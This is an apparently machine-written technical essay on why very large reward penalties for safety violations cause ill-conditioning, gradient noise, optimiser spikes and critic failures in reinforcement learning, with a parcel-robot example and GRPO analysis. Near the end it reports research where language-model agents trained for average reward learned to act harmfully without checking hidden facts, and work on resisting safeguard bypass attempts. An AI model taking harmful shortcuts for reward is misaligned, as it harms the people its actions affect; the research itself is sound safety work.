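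A policy can be described by its state-action frequencies, meaning how often per episode it is expected to take each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted if the return is discounted. The expected return J is the sum of each frequency times its reward, and the expected cost K is the sum of each frequency times its cost. Both are linear in the frequencies, so J − M·K is too. Its second derivative is therefore zero, and M adds no curvature in these coordinates.

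The parcel robot shows the difference. Let q be the share of trips on which it takes the short route past the stairwell. Its return before penalties is 0.67 + 0.18q, and its risk of a fall is 0.01q. With a reward penalty, the best q drops to zero as soon as M passes 18. If the designer instead subtracts ρ/2 times the square of the risk, the best q is 1,800/ρ whenever ρ is above 1,800. Reducing q to one short-route trip in a thousand takes a ρ of 1.8 million, and no finite ρ reduces it to zero.

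A reward penalty therefore behaves like an exact penalty, and it is one when the limit is zero. A probability can't be negative, so its excess over a limit of zero is the probability itself, and M·K is the linear penalty with coefficient M. When the limit is above zero, the two differ because the reward penalty also applies to accidents that the limit allows. Under standard conditions, the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalised problem once the coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier, according to the textbook chapter's theorem on linear penalties. The robot's threshold of 18 is such a multiplier.

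According to *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), when the unknowns are network parameters, a guarantee about the global minimum requires finite multipliers for which the objective plus the violations weighted by those multipliers is nowhere lower than the objective at the constrained solution. When the unknowns are frequencies, such multipliers exist for any solvable task with finitely many states and actions, because such a task is a linear program. They may not exist for a network that can represent only some policies.

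The classical argument for a very large coefficient doesn't carry over to reward penalties, which only have to exceed their thresholds. A quadratic penalty needs a large ρ to bring the solution close to the constraint, and a large ρ makes the problem worse conditioned.

### Curvature in the network's parameters

Training doesn't adjust frequencies directly. It adjusts parameters, and probabilities are not linear in those. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the robot's choice of route, and the probability of the short route is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the two-action case of the softmax function with which networks usually turn scores into probabilities. At M = 1,000,000 the loss is about 10,000p plus a constant. Its slope in θ is 10,000·p(1 − p), and its curvature is

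10,000·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The curvature peaks at about 960, when p is near 0.21. At M = 36, twice the threshold, the factor of 10,000 falls to 0.18 and the peak curvature to about 0.017. So a larger M does make the loss steeper in parameter space along directions that change the risk.

The same factor appears in formulas for real networks. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the policy-gradient loss for a sampled action is the negative log-probability times a number such as the return or the advantage. The diagonal of its Hessian scales with that number, and a penalty of M produces numbers of order M. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the Hessian for the last layer of a language model, which also has the advantage as a factor. The other factors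 depend on the action probabilities and the features that feed into the layer.

Unlike in the toy problem, the curvature shrinks as the robot learns to avoid the short route, because p(1 − p) shrinks. At M = 1,000,000 the curvature is 97 when p is 0.01, about 1 when p is one in ten thousand, and 0.01 when p is one in a million. This is softmax saturation, in which changes in θ hardly affect a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. By contrast, the curvature of the quadratic penalty is still 1 + ρ at the solution. For a policy of this kind, M therefore causes ill-conditioning mainly while the policy still breaks the rule often.

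That period can take many updates. Suppose the robot also has two equally safe ways of handing over a parcel, one worth 0.1 more than the other, and a separate parameter controls this choice. Both the route and the handover start at even odds. The slope for the route is 2,500, so the step size must be 0.0004 to keep the first change in θ down to 1. The slope for the handover is 0.025, so at that step size its parameter would take about 100,000 updates to move by 1. At M = 36, the same rule allows a much larger step size, and the handover parameter takes about two updates to move that far.

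The designer could raise the step size again once the risk has fallen, or accept a huge first step. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves θ by 250 and cuts the probability of taking the short route to below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That does no harm if the short route is bad, but if the penalty came from a faulty sensor, the slope is now too close to zero for gradient descent to reverse the update. In a real network, where decisions share parameters, a step that large would also change thousands of other decisions.

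### What Adam and trust regions change

Few researchers train networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so if every gradient grows a thousandfold, the updates stay about the same. Adam also handles the robot's two separate parameters, and would handle x1 and x2 in the toy problem, because it scales each parameter's update separately.

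Scaling each parameter separately can fail when the steep direction mixes several parameters. Rotating the toy problem by 45 degrees changes the penalty to ρ(x1 + x2)²/4. The loss then has the same curvature, 1 + ρ/2, in x1 and x2, so separate scaling shrinks both equally and the condition number stays at 1 + ρ.

*AutoBalance* (An, Si and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a simplified version of Adam on a sum of two quadratic losses, one well-conditioned and one badly conditioned. The bound on Adam's convergence still worsens with the condition number of the sum. The paper proposes giving each loss its own copy of Adam and adding the resulting updates. In one test, the ratio between the sizes of the two losses' raw gradients varied over several orders of magnitude, while the separate updates stayed about equal in size.

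The analysis by An and colleagues assumes that one setting of the parameters minimises both losses, but the robot's delivery reward favours the short route and the penalty opposes it. Applying the idea to reward penalties would give the two signals updates of equal size, which would discard the relative weight that M was supposed to set.

Trust-region methods limit how much each update may change the policy's action probabilities, which prevents the leap of 250 in θ. In the example with two choices, if the KL divergence (the usual measure of change) is capped at 0.01 per update, the probability of the short route falls from one half to almost nothing in about 11 updates, whether M is 1,000 or 1,000,000. During those updates, the route choice takes up almost all of the permitted change and the handover barely improves. Afterwards, nearly all of the permitted change goes to the handover.

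With exact gradients, a trust region removes most of the damage in this small example because training first reduces the penalty and then improves the task reward. For quadratic penalties, Cartis, in *Penalty methods and augmented Lagrangian methods for nonlinear programming*, instead recommends building the steep penalty terms into the shape of the trust region, so that progress is comparable in all directions. The shape of the usual trust region for a policy depends only on the action probabilities, not on M. A network with thousands of risky decisions may also never finish reducing the penalty, particularly when training has to estimate the gradients from rare accidents.

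### Measured Hessians of penalised networks

The best-studied penalised losses in deep learning come from physics. A physics-informed neural network learns a function that solves a differential equation, such as the equation for a travelling wave. Its loss is a weighted sum of two kinds of squared error. The first, the residual, measures how far the function is from satisfying the equation at sampled points. The second measures how far the function is from known values at the boundary or the starting time. This loss is a quadratic penalty on a neural network, and several groups have measured its Hessian.

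*Challenges in Training PINNs* (Rathore, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian after training on three equations. The largest were above 1,000 for a reaction equation, above 10,000 for a convection equation and above 100,000 for a wave equation, while many others were close to zero. L-BFGS, an optimiser that approximates the curvature from successive gradients, reduced the condition number by a factor of at least 1,000. Running Adam and then L-BFGS gave a solution error 14 times smaller than Adam alone on the convection equation and 6 times smaller on the wave equation.

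Condition numbers from different papers are hard to compare because many of these Hessians have eigenvalues that are zero or nearly so. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) divides by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in such cases. *Predictions with limited data* (2025) reports eigenvalues from about 10 down to 10⁻⁴⁸, a ratio of about 10⁴⁹, but gives an "effective" condition number of about 61, which must exclude the tiny eigenvalues. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) describes its measured condition number only as extremely large.

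The penalty weight does matter in these networks. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) varied the weight on the residual in a convection problem. A larger weight made the loss surface more complex and harder to optimise. A smaller weight made optimisation easier but produced solutions that violated the equation, and no setting solved the problem. Training on an easy version of the equation first and making it harder in stages helped much more, in one case cutting the error from 90% to 2%.

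De Ryck and colleagues computed the condition number exactly for a simpler model, a weighted sum of sines and cosines. The condition number was clearly lowest at an intermediate boundary weight, and rose when the weight was smaller or larger. The differential equation alone doesn't determine the function's average height, so the loss is completely flat in one direction until the boundary penalty adds curvature. In the smallest case, the best possible weight gave a condition number of 5.83, while building the boundary condition into the model gave 4 or 1, depending on the method. Something similar may happen with a reward penalty when the task reward is the same for safe and unsafe actions, because only the penalty then gives the policy a gradient to follow.

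The size of the measured eigenvalues is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, however, because much of it comes from the derivatives in the differential equations, and the robot's reward function contains no derivatives. According to the theorem in *PMosFM*, the largest eigenvalue that a residual penalty adds grows with the weight and with h^(−2p), where h is the grid spacing and p is the order of the equation. For a second-order equation on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the second factor alone is 10⁸. Rathore and colleagues likewise trace most of the ill-conditioning to the residual, which contains the derivatives. *An analysis and solution of ill-conditioning in physics-informed neural networks* (2024) adds that unbalanced weights explain only part of the ill-conditioning, since it persists when the model satisfies the boundary conditions by construction.

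Not everyone agrees that conditioning makes these networks fail. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) argues that the network drives the loss close to zero at the sampled points but is wrong between them. Rathore and colleagues saw some runs like this on the reaction equation, where the loss was almost zero but the error was about 100%. Better optimisation of the same loss would not have fixed those runs.

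*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) plots the Hessian eigenvalues of both the policy network and the critic for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on two simulated control tasks. A few eigenvalues are large and the rest lie close to zero, so an agent's loss can be badly conditioned even without a very large safety penalty M. The plots don't show how much worse M would make the conditioning. Measuring that would require running the same task at several penalty sizes. The softmax calculation suggests measuring early in those runs, while the policy still causes accidents, because the steep directions may have flattened out by the end of training.

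## Noisy gradients from rare, large penalties

The curvature calculations used exact gradients, but a real training run estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled episodes. If a forbidden outcome happens once in ten thousand episodes, most batches contain no example of it. The resulting noise is separate from ill-conditioning, since it affects even a perfectly conditioned loss, and knowing the curvature doesn't remove it. Reducing the noise takes more episodes, better-chosen episodes, or steps small enough for it to average out over many batches.

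### The variance of a rare penalty

Suppose an episode incurs the penalty M with probability p and otherwise incurs nothing. The average penalty is Mp and the average squared penalty is M²p, so the variance is

M²p − (Mp)² = M²p(1 − p)

Suppose also that the behaviour behind these violations raises the task return by about 1 over an alternative that causes none. To deter the behaviour, M must then exceed a threshold of 1/p, so the variance is at least (1 − p)/p, or about 1/p when p is small. With p = 0.0001, the return has a standard deviation of at least about 100, in a task where the rewards are around 1. Raising M further above the threshold adds more noise, because the variance grows with the square of M.

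If each episode has a small probability p of a violation with penalty M, the relative error in the average penalty after n episodes is about 1/√(np), regardless of M. An estimate accurate to 10% therefore takes about 100 violations. However, a larger M adds noise that makes it harder to learn everything else that affects the return.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, proved a version of this result that includes ordinary rewards. In their example, a car learns to overtake. Its return R is −r if it has an accident, which happens with probability p, and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Their lemma gives

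Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + (1 − p))² = (p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)² ≈ pr²

where the approximation holds for r ≥ 1/p. The proof is short. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that keeping the accident probability down to p requires r to be much larger than 1/p. For a target of p = 10⁻⁹, an r of 10¹⁰ would give a variance of about 10¹¹.

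They add that a learner needs about 1/p episodes on average before it sees a single accident, which they treat as a lower bound for any algorithm that learns from the expected return. They conclude that the problem requires a different design, not better numerical conditioning. In their design, a learned policy chooses only "desires", such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. A non-learned planner then finds a matching trajectory, subject to hard constraints such as staying on the road and away from other cars. They tested this on a merge in which cars from both sides have to cross over, but call the test a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data.

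This argument is convincing for accident rates like 10⁻⁹ but much less so for common accidents. The parcel robot's short route has a 1% risk. At M = 36, twice the threshold, the penalty has a standard deviation of only about 3.6, so about 1,300 episodes are enough to estimate the average penalty to within 0.1.

### Batches of a thousand episodes

Suppose each episode has a probability p = 0.0001 of a violation, the penalty M is 1,000,000, and each update uses a batch of 1,000 episodes. About 90% of batches contain no violation, since 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. In those batches the penalty has no effect, and if the risky behaviour earns more task reward, the update makes it more likely. Most of the remaining batches contain exactly one violation, which lowers the batch's average return by 1,000.

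The standard deviation per episode is 10,000, so the standard error of the average over n episodes is 10,000/√n. Reducing it to 0.1, the size of a modest improvement at the task, takes 10¹⁰ episodes. Without the penalty, if the task return had a standard deviation of 0.5, 25 episodes would give the same precision.

| M | Standard deviation per episode | Effect of one violation on the batch average | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
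|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |

The first row is the threshold for a benefit of 1. Setting M a hundred times higher multiplies the number of episodes by ten thousand.

The noise also affects choices that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the mailroom has two equally safe doorways, and the quicker one is worth 0.1 more. If the robot leaves by the quicker one and later falls down the stairs, a basic policy-gradient update makes every action in that episode less likely, including the choice of doorway. Falls after each choice balance out only over a great many falls. If the robot uses each doorway half the time, measuring the difference between them to within 0.1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

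The standard way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, such as a critic's estimate, from the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the baseline would be very hard to estimate. Even an exact baseline would help little in this example. The average penalty is 100, so subtracting the baseline changes the signal from −1,000,000 to −999,900 in a violating episode and from 0 to +100 in an ordinary one. In practice, the critic's errors add to this noise.

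Recording costs separately from rewards lets a designer measure the doorway difference from about a hundred episodes. However, an update that follows the gradient of J − M·K combines the two signals again, which brings back the noise.

### A spike in the optimiser

The rare batch that contains a violation produces a far larger gradient than usual. Many training runs use gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set maximum. Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, so the update still moves away from the violation, but any ordinary task signal in that batch shrinks by the same factor as the rest of the gradient, here about 1,000.

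Clipping also weakens the penalty relative to the gradients from other batches. Suppose a difference of 1 in return produces a gradient of length 1, and that the maximum length is also 1. Without clipping, the average push away from the violation is Mp = 100, which outweighs any smaller benefit. With clipping, the push has strength 1 in about one batch in ten, while in the other nine the gradient points towards the risky behaviour with a strength proportional to its benefit. A benefit of slightly more than 0.1 is then enough to make the average gradient point towards the risky behaviour. Raising M to a billion wouldn't change this, because the gradients from batches with violations are already at the maximum length. Larger batches would change it. With 10,000 episodes per batch, about 63% of batches contain a violation, so the average gradient points away from the risky behaviour.

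A single spike is harder for Adam to handle than gradients that are always large. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With the common setting beta2 = 0.999, each new squared gradient gets a weight of one thousandth in the second average. If ordinary gradients have size 1, one gradient of 1,000 raises the average square from 1 to about 1,001. The square root rises to about 32, so later steps are about 30 times smaller than usual.

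Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, analyse a single spike of this kind. They measure how long it takes for the spike's contribution to the average square to fall to 1. Here the condition is

0.001 × 0.999^t × 1,000² ≤ 1

which takes about 6,900 steps. Even then, steps are still about 30% shorter than normal. Adding up the shortfall over the whole recovery gives a loss of about 5,600 ordinary steps of progress.

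The immediate jump is much less severe. With Adam's usual settings, Patitucci and Mokhtari's bound on any single step is about 7.3 times the learning rate, however large the spike. For a thousandfold spike, the first step is about three times the normal size, and momentum moves the parameters a total of about 32 normal steps in the spike's direction. If Adam's average of squared gradients decays faster than its average of gradients, later steps can grow with the size of the spike. Patitucci and Mokhtari prevent this by dividing each gradient, before averaging, by an estimate of how much recent gradients have varied around their running mean. But the spike still affects that estimate, so the slow recovery remains.

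In the worked example, a violation occurs about every ten batches, which is too often for Adam's average squared gradient to decay in between. The average settles near 100,000, so ordinary batches produce steps about 300 times smaller than they would without the penalty. Adam still divides the penalty and the task signal by the same number, so M keeps its relative weight for any one parameter, unlike under clipping.

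Spikes of this size also occur in language-model training without any penalty. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found gradients up to 1,000 times the typical size while training models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Setting these gradients to zero improved the final model in their test. They propose periodically resetting both of Adam's averages and scaling spikes down while keeping their direction.

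Resetting the averages should also help after a penalty spike, since it removes the long slowdown. Zeroing or shrinking the spike is riskier, because in this example the spike is the only evidence the policy gets that the stairwell is dangerous. In ordinary language-model training, a spike is probably a nuisance.

### Forgetting the catastrophe

Even an algorithm that copes with the noise can forget what it has learned about a rare disaster. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the return from each action by training on past steps stored in a replay buffer, which often holds only the most recent ones. Once the parcel robot reliably avoids the stairwell, new safe steps push the old falls out of the buffer, and no remaining data keeps the predicted value of the stairwell low. As the network changes for other reasons, that prediction can drift upwards until the robot tries the stairwell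 door again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) argues that large negative rewards don't solve the problem for typical DQNs because the network forgets falls that are no longer in its replay buffer. A larger penalty M might slow the drift in the network's value estimates, but M has no effect on updates once the buffer contains no falls. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, because falls become an ever smaller share of the data. A table of values doesn't forget in this way, because the entry for a state doesn't change while the state goes unvisited.

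Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer, and the danger buffer keeps every state it receives. The method subtracts λF from the DQN's target for an action, where F is the fear model's prediction for the next state and λ is a fixed "fear factor".

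Lipton and colleagues tested this with small networks, mostly over five runs:

- In Adventure Seeker, a toy problem that they designed to expose the failure, an ordinary DQN kept returning to the catastrophe. With a fear factor of 40, every agent learned to avoid it indefinitely.
- In Cart-Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, an ordinary DQN typically suffered 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps after a few hundred.
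- In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same. In Asteroids it improved both.

Early warning also mattered in the Cart-Pole runs. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the cart could no longer recover. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these graded warnings gave the DQN a richer signal. They therefore extended the warning period to 20 steps. Part of the benefit may also be that a frequent small penalty is less noisy than a rare large one.

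They also tried sampling stored failures more often within the DQN's own training, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. Replaying failures may therefore not be enough without a separate model to learn from them. The fear model also doesn't justify an enormous penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the method lowers average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the optimal policy enters a danger zone. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With λ at a million, the bound is 1,000, which is no guarantee because average reward can't fall by more than 1.

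Recent work still uses separate buffers. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a simulated four-legged robot together with a network that predicts whether it will fall within a fixed number of steps. They store safe and unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, so that the network doesn't lose its ability to predict falls as they become rare. A filter uses the predictions to correct the robot's actions. Under disturbances, the robot stayed up more often than one trained without a filter or with a filter that looks only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best, and predicting 50 steps ahead tended to worsen the robot's performance. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the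 buffers. *Real-DRL* (2025) argues that random replay can't guarantee enough safety-critical cases, and varies the mix of two buffers according to how safe the system's current state is.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use stored failures to train language models that reason before they answer. When a monitoring model detects that the reasoning has become unsafe, they cut it off, store the fragment, and later have the language model continue from it. A safe and helpful outcome earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the method needs no large penalty. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became more resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Unlike Lipton and colleagues, they discard the oldest failures when the buffer is full, because those came from an outdated version of the model. This keeps the examples relevant but might allow an old mistake to return.

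### Producing violations on purpose

A simulator can supply violations that ordinary training would rarely encounter. Suppose the robot falls exactly when a wheel slips by the stairwell door, and the simulator can cause this slip in a share q of episodes instead of the natural share p. Training then multiplies the contribution of each slip episode by p/q, and of each other episode by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which leaves the average unchanged. This is importance sampling. It reduces the variance of the penalty from M²p(1 − p) to

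M²p²(1/q − 1)

With q = 0.5, p = 0.0001 and M = 1,000,000, the standard deviation falls from 10,000 to 100, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes a million episodes instead of ten billion. If M were 10,000, reducing the penalty's noise to that level would take only about a hundred episodes. Sampling can therefore avoid the limit of 1/p episodes if someone can produce the dangerous situation and knows how often it occurs naturally.

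Without the weights, slip episodes would count about 10,000 times as much as they should relative to ordinary ones, which has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying M by 10,000.

It is hard to choose what to oversample. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a gradient to which ordinary driving contributes nothing on average. If ordinary and critical moments produce squared gradients of similar size, ignoring the ordinary ones reduces the variance at least in proportion to the rarity of the critical ones, or at least a millionfold if one sample in a million is critical. With a very large M, however, violations produce much larger squared gradients and account for nearly all of the variance, so ignoring ordinary episodes removes almost none of it. Liu and Feng also warn against training on crashes alone, because the gradient also depends on near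 misses that the car handled well.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a variance formula under which the best sampling rate for a scenario is proportional to its natural frequency times the size of its gradient. The paper points out that the risk of failure may be a poor guide to gradient size, because some failures are unavoidable under any policy, while a successful near miss may have a large gradient when the policy learns from demonstrations. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which uses aggressive simulated traffic to train self-driving cars, describes how such training can remove useful gradients and leave the policy overly conservative.

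Another approach changes how the agent acts while collecting data. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) collects data with a policy chosen to minimise the variance of the gradient, then corrects for the difference between that policy and the one being trained. If accidents cause most of the variance, the data-collecting policy would have to cause more accidents, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in the real world.

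Better sampling also can't fix an objective that favours taking the risk. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents on harmless requests in which a hidden fact sometimes made the obvious action harmful. On one benchmark, this happened in 10% of episodes at deployment, so the share was raised to 40% in training and the results were reweighted to match deployment. Standard training to maximise average reward still made the agents less safe. For one model, harm in the risky episodes rose from 31% to 86%, because acting without checking brought a higher average reward. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 did not fix this, partly because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of attempts. An objective that gives the worst attempts most of the weight reduced harm to zero for that model on that benchmark. On another benchmark, the same model caused harm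 in nearly 100% of risky episodes after standard training and in 67% with the new objective.

Rarity also makes the finished policy hard to check. Plain sampling needs about a billion attempts to observe an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ once. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter a language model's weights to make the event common, then correct the estimate for the change. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

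## Large penalties in critics, normalisation and number formats

Better sampling gives the training algorithm more violations to learn from, but a penalty still goes through several steps before it changes the policy. A critic has to predict it, many algorithms rescale it, and the computer stores it with limited precision. These steps all work best when the numbers are similar in size.

### Fitting a cliff

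A critic usually learns by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a target, such as the return that followed. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 parcel trips, one of which ended in a fall with a penalty of M = 1,000,000, and the critic predicts about 0.6 for every trip. The fall adds about 10¹² to the total squared error, while the other 999 trips together add less than 1,000, so nearly all of the update goes into fitting the fall.

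The correct predictions also drop abruptly, from perhaps 0.8 in the corridor to −1,000,000 in the stairwell, and the network's shared parameters spread part of the penalty to nearby safe squares. An error of 0.01% of the penalty is 100, more than 500 times the difference between arriving by the short route (0.86) and by the long one (0.67).

Most critics also learn partly from their own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. The target for a square is the reward plus gamma times the prediction for the next square. If the prediction beside the door is 100 too low, the target one step earlier is 99 too low, and the target 69 steps earlier is still about 50 too low. Later updates can correct these errors, but until then the policy learns from estimates that make safe squares look dangerous.

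*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why large targets disturb a network's earlier layers even more than its last one. Both the last layer's weights and the prediction errors grow in proportion to the targets. The update to the earlier layers is proportional to their product, so it quadruples each time the targets double. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network was trained to convert binary inputs into integers up to 1,023, but every thousandth target was 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a step size so small that the network's error barely fell between these large targets.

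### Learning after the penalty stops

Large targets can also leave a network less able to learn later, a problem known as plasticity loss. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match images with random targets, all shifted by the same constant, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even when these were centred on zero. Their analysis suggests that the network encodes the constant in one direction of its internal features, which then becomes much larger than the others. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network, only partly helped, particularly with centred targets.

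A critic with a very large M may go through a similar sequence. While the robot falls on 1% of its trips, its average return at M = 1,000,000 is about −10,000. Once the robot avoids the stairs, the critic has to learn differences of 0.1 around an average of 0.67. The match isn't exact because penalties are rare extremes, not a constant shift. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a mechanism that fits penalties better, in which large squared errors produce large gradients that can make the network's parameters grow rapidly.

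*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats runaway predictions as one mechanism that may cause severe plasticity loss. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 612 training runs on simulated robots, using wide critics without normalisation. Some critics kept learning even when more than three quarters of the units in a layer were dormant. Fast early growth in the predicted values was a much better warning than dormancy that a critic would break down. Adding layer normalisation on one walking task cut breakdowns from 17 of 32 runs to none, but also lowered the median return.

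Safety penalties didn't cause the growth in those runs, but the threshold for detecting a breakdown is useful for scale. A run was stopped when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸. With the experiments' batch size of 2,048, a single unpredicted penalty of 1,000,000 gives an average squared error of about 5 × 10⁸.

### Shrinking the targets

The simplest remedy is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, as the original DQN did on Atari games. Clipping makes the critic easier to train by changing the task. A fall down the stairs now gets the same reward as any mishap with a penalty of 1. Clipping also reduces M to 1, far below the parcel robot's threshold of 18, so the short route past the stairwell becomes optimal again.

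PopArt, by van Hasselt and colleagues, instead tracks the mean and standard deviation of the targets and trains the network on normalised targets. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer to keep the critic's unnormalised predictions the same. Across 57 Atari games, typical gradient sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and less than two with PopArt. In Ms. Pac-Man, where clipping had made ghosts and pellets worth the same, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games.

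PopArt also limits how large a normalised target can be. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, no normalised target exceeds 100 in size. But a penalty of 1,000,000 raises the standard deviation to about 10,000, which shrinks a task difference of 0.1 to 0.00001. The network no longer receives a huge update, but it has to learn the ordinary returns much more precisely.

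Implementations may also cap the scale. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) caps it at a million to prevent numerical problems, while *Return-based Scaling* (2021) caps it at 1,000. With the lower cap, this penalty would become a target of about −1,000. *Return-based Scaling* also found that Adam cancels out many differences in scale, and that agents trained without such an optimiser performed at around chance level. However, Adam does not change the penalty's size relative to ordinary returns.

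Another option is to compress large values. *Return-based Scaling* gives a square-root transform, sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1), which turns −1,000,000 into −999. The logarithmic version, sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1), turns it into −13.8. Both still rank a fall below a bump, but they distort averages. Suppose a route has a 0.5% chance of a fall and otherwise returns 0.86, for a true average of about −5,000. A critic that averages the logarithmic values gets 0.55, which converts back to 0.73 and ranks the route above the safe one at 0.67. With the square root, the estimate is about −31, which greatly understates the penalty but still ranks the route below the safe one.

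A critic can also treat predicting returns as classification, assigning probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, point out that the squared-error gradient at the network's output grows without limit as the error increases, while the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, never exceeds √2. They compared 12 critic designs on a simulated dog and measured the Hessian at 20 points in training. Cross-entropy gave a better-conditioned loss than squared error, and better-conditioned critics tended to earn higher returns.

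The list of returns still has to include the penalty. If XQC's 101 values were spread evenly from −1,000,000 to about zero, they would be 10,000 apart, and the probabilities used to represent returns of 0.86 and 0.67 would differ by only 0.00002. XQC avoids such a wide list by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of the return, but when a penalty is rare and enormous, this division shrinks the ordinary rewards, as PopArt does.

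### A separate critic for costs

If the designer trains one critic on the task reward and another on the cost, the penalty doesn't affect the reward critic, and the cost critic predicts only the probability of a fall. But the difference in scale, like the sampling noise, returns when training combines the two signals. With M = 1,000,000, an error of 0.0001 in the predicted probability counts as much as 100 parcels.

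Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe But Not Sorry* that cost critics also struggle when costs are rare or noisy. One remedy is to bias the critic's estimates upwards, but this can flatten the differences between actions that the policy needs to learn from. Bethell and colleagues concentrate the bias on actions that are both uncertain and costly. On one navigation task, this reduced the mean squared error of the cost gradient to 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary cost critic and 1.95 for one with the bias everywhere. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Average cost was 5.05, compared with 5.65 for the ordinary critic and 5.28 for the one with the bias everywhere, and the spread was more than 1 in each case. The cost limit was 5.

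### One penalty in a group of eight

Some algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), do not use a critic. GRPO, which is widely used for language models, samples several outputs for the same prompt. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the robot's language model writes eight delivery notes. Seven get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the eighth contains something forbidden and gets −1,000. The mean is about −124.5 and the standard deviation about 331, so the forbidden note has an advantage of −2.65 and the others all have advantages of about 0.38.

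| Reward of the forbidden note | Its advantage | Gap between the best and worst of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| (seven ordinary notes alone) | – | 3.1 |
| −1 | −2.46 | 1.2 |
| −10 | −2.64 | 0.20 |
| −1,000 | −2.65 | 0.002 |
| −1,000,000 | −2.65 | 0.000002 |

A larger penalty barely strengthens the training signal against the forbidden note, and it nearly erases the differences among the others. At −1,000, training reinforces the worst ordinary note almost as much as the best. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in general that as one reward in a group of G becomes extreme, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size (√7 here) and the differences among the other advantages vanish.

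The limit depends on how many samples the algorithm normalises together. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), the pool contains every step of several episodes, up to about 200 in all, and the limit is about 14. Normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven of eight outputs tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, however small the difference. (The limit is 2.47 instead of 2.65 under a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.)

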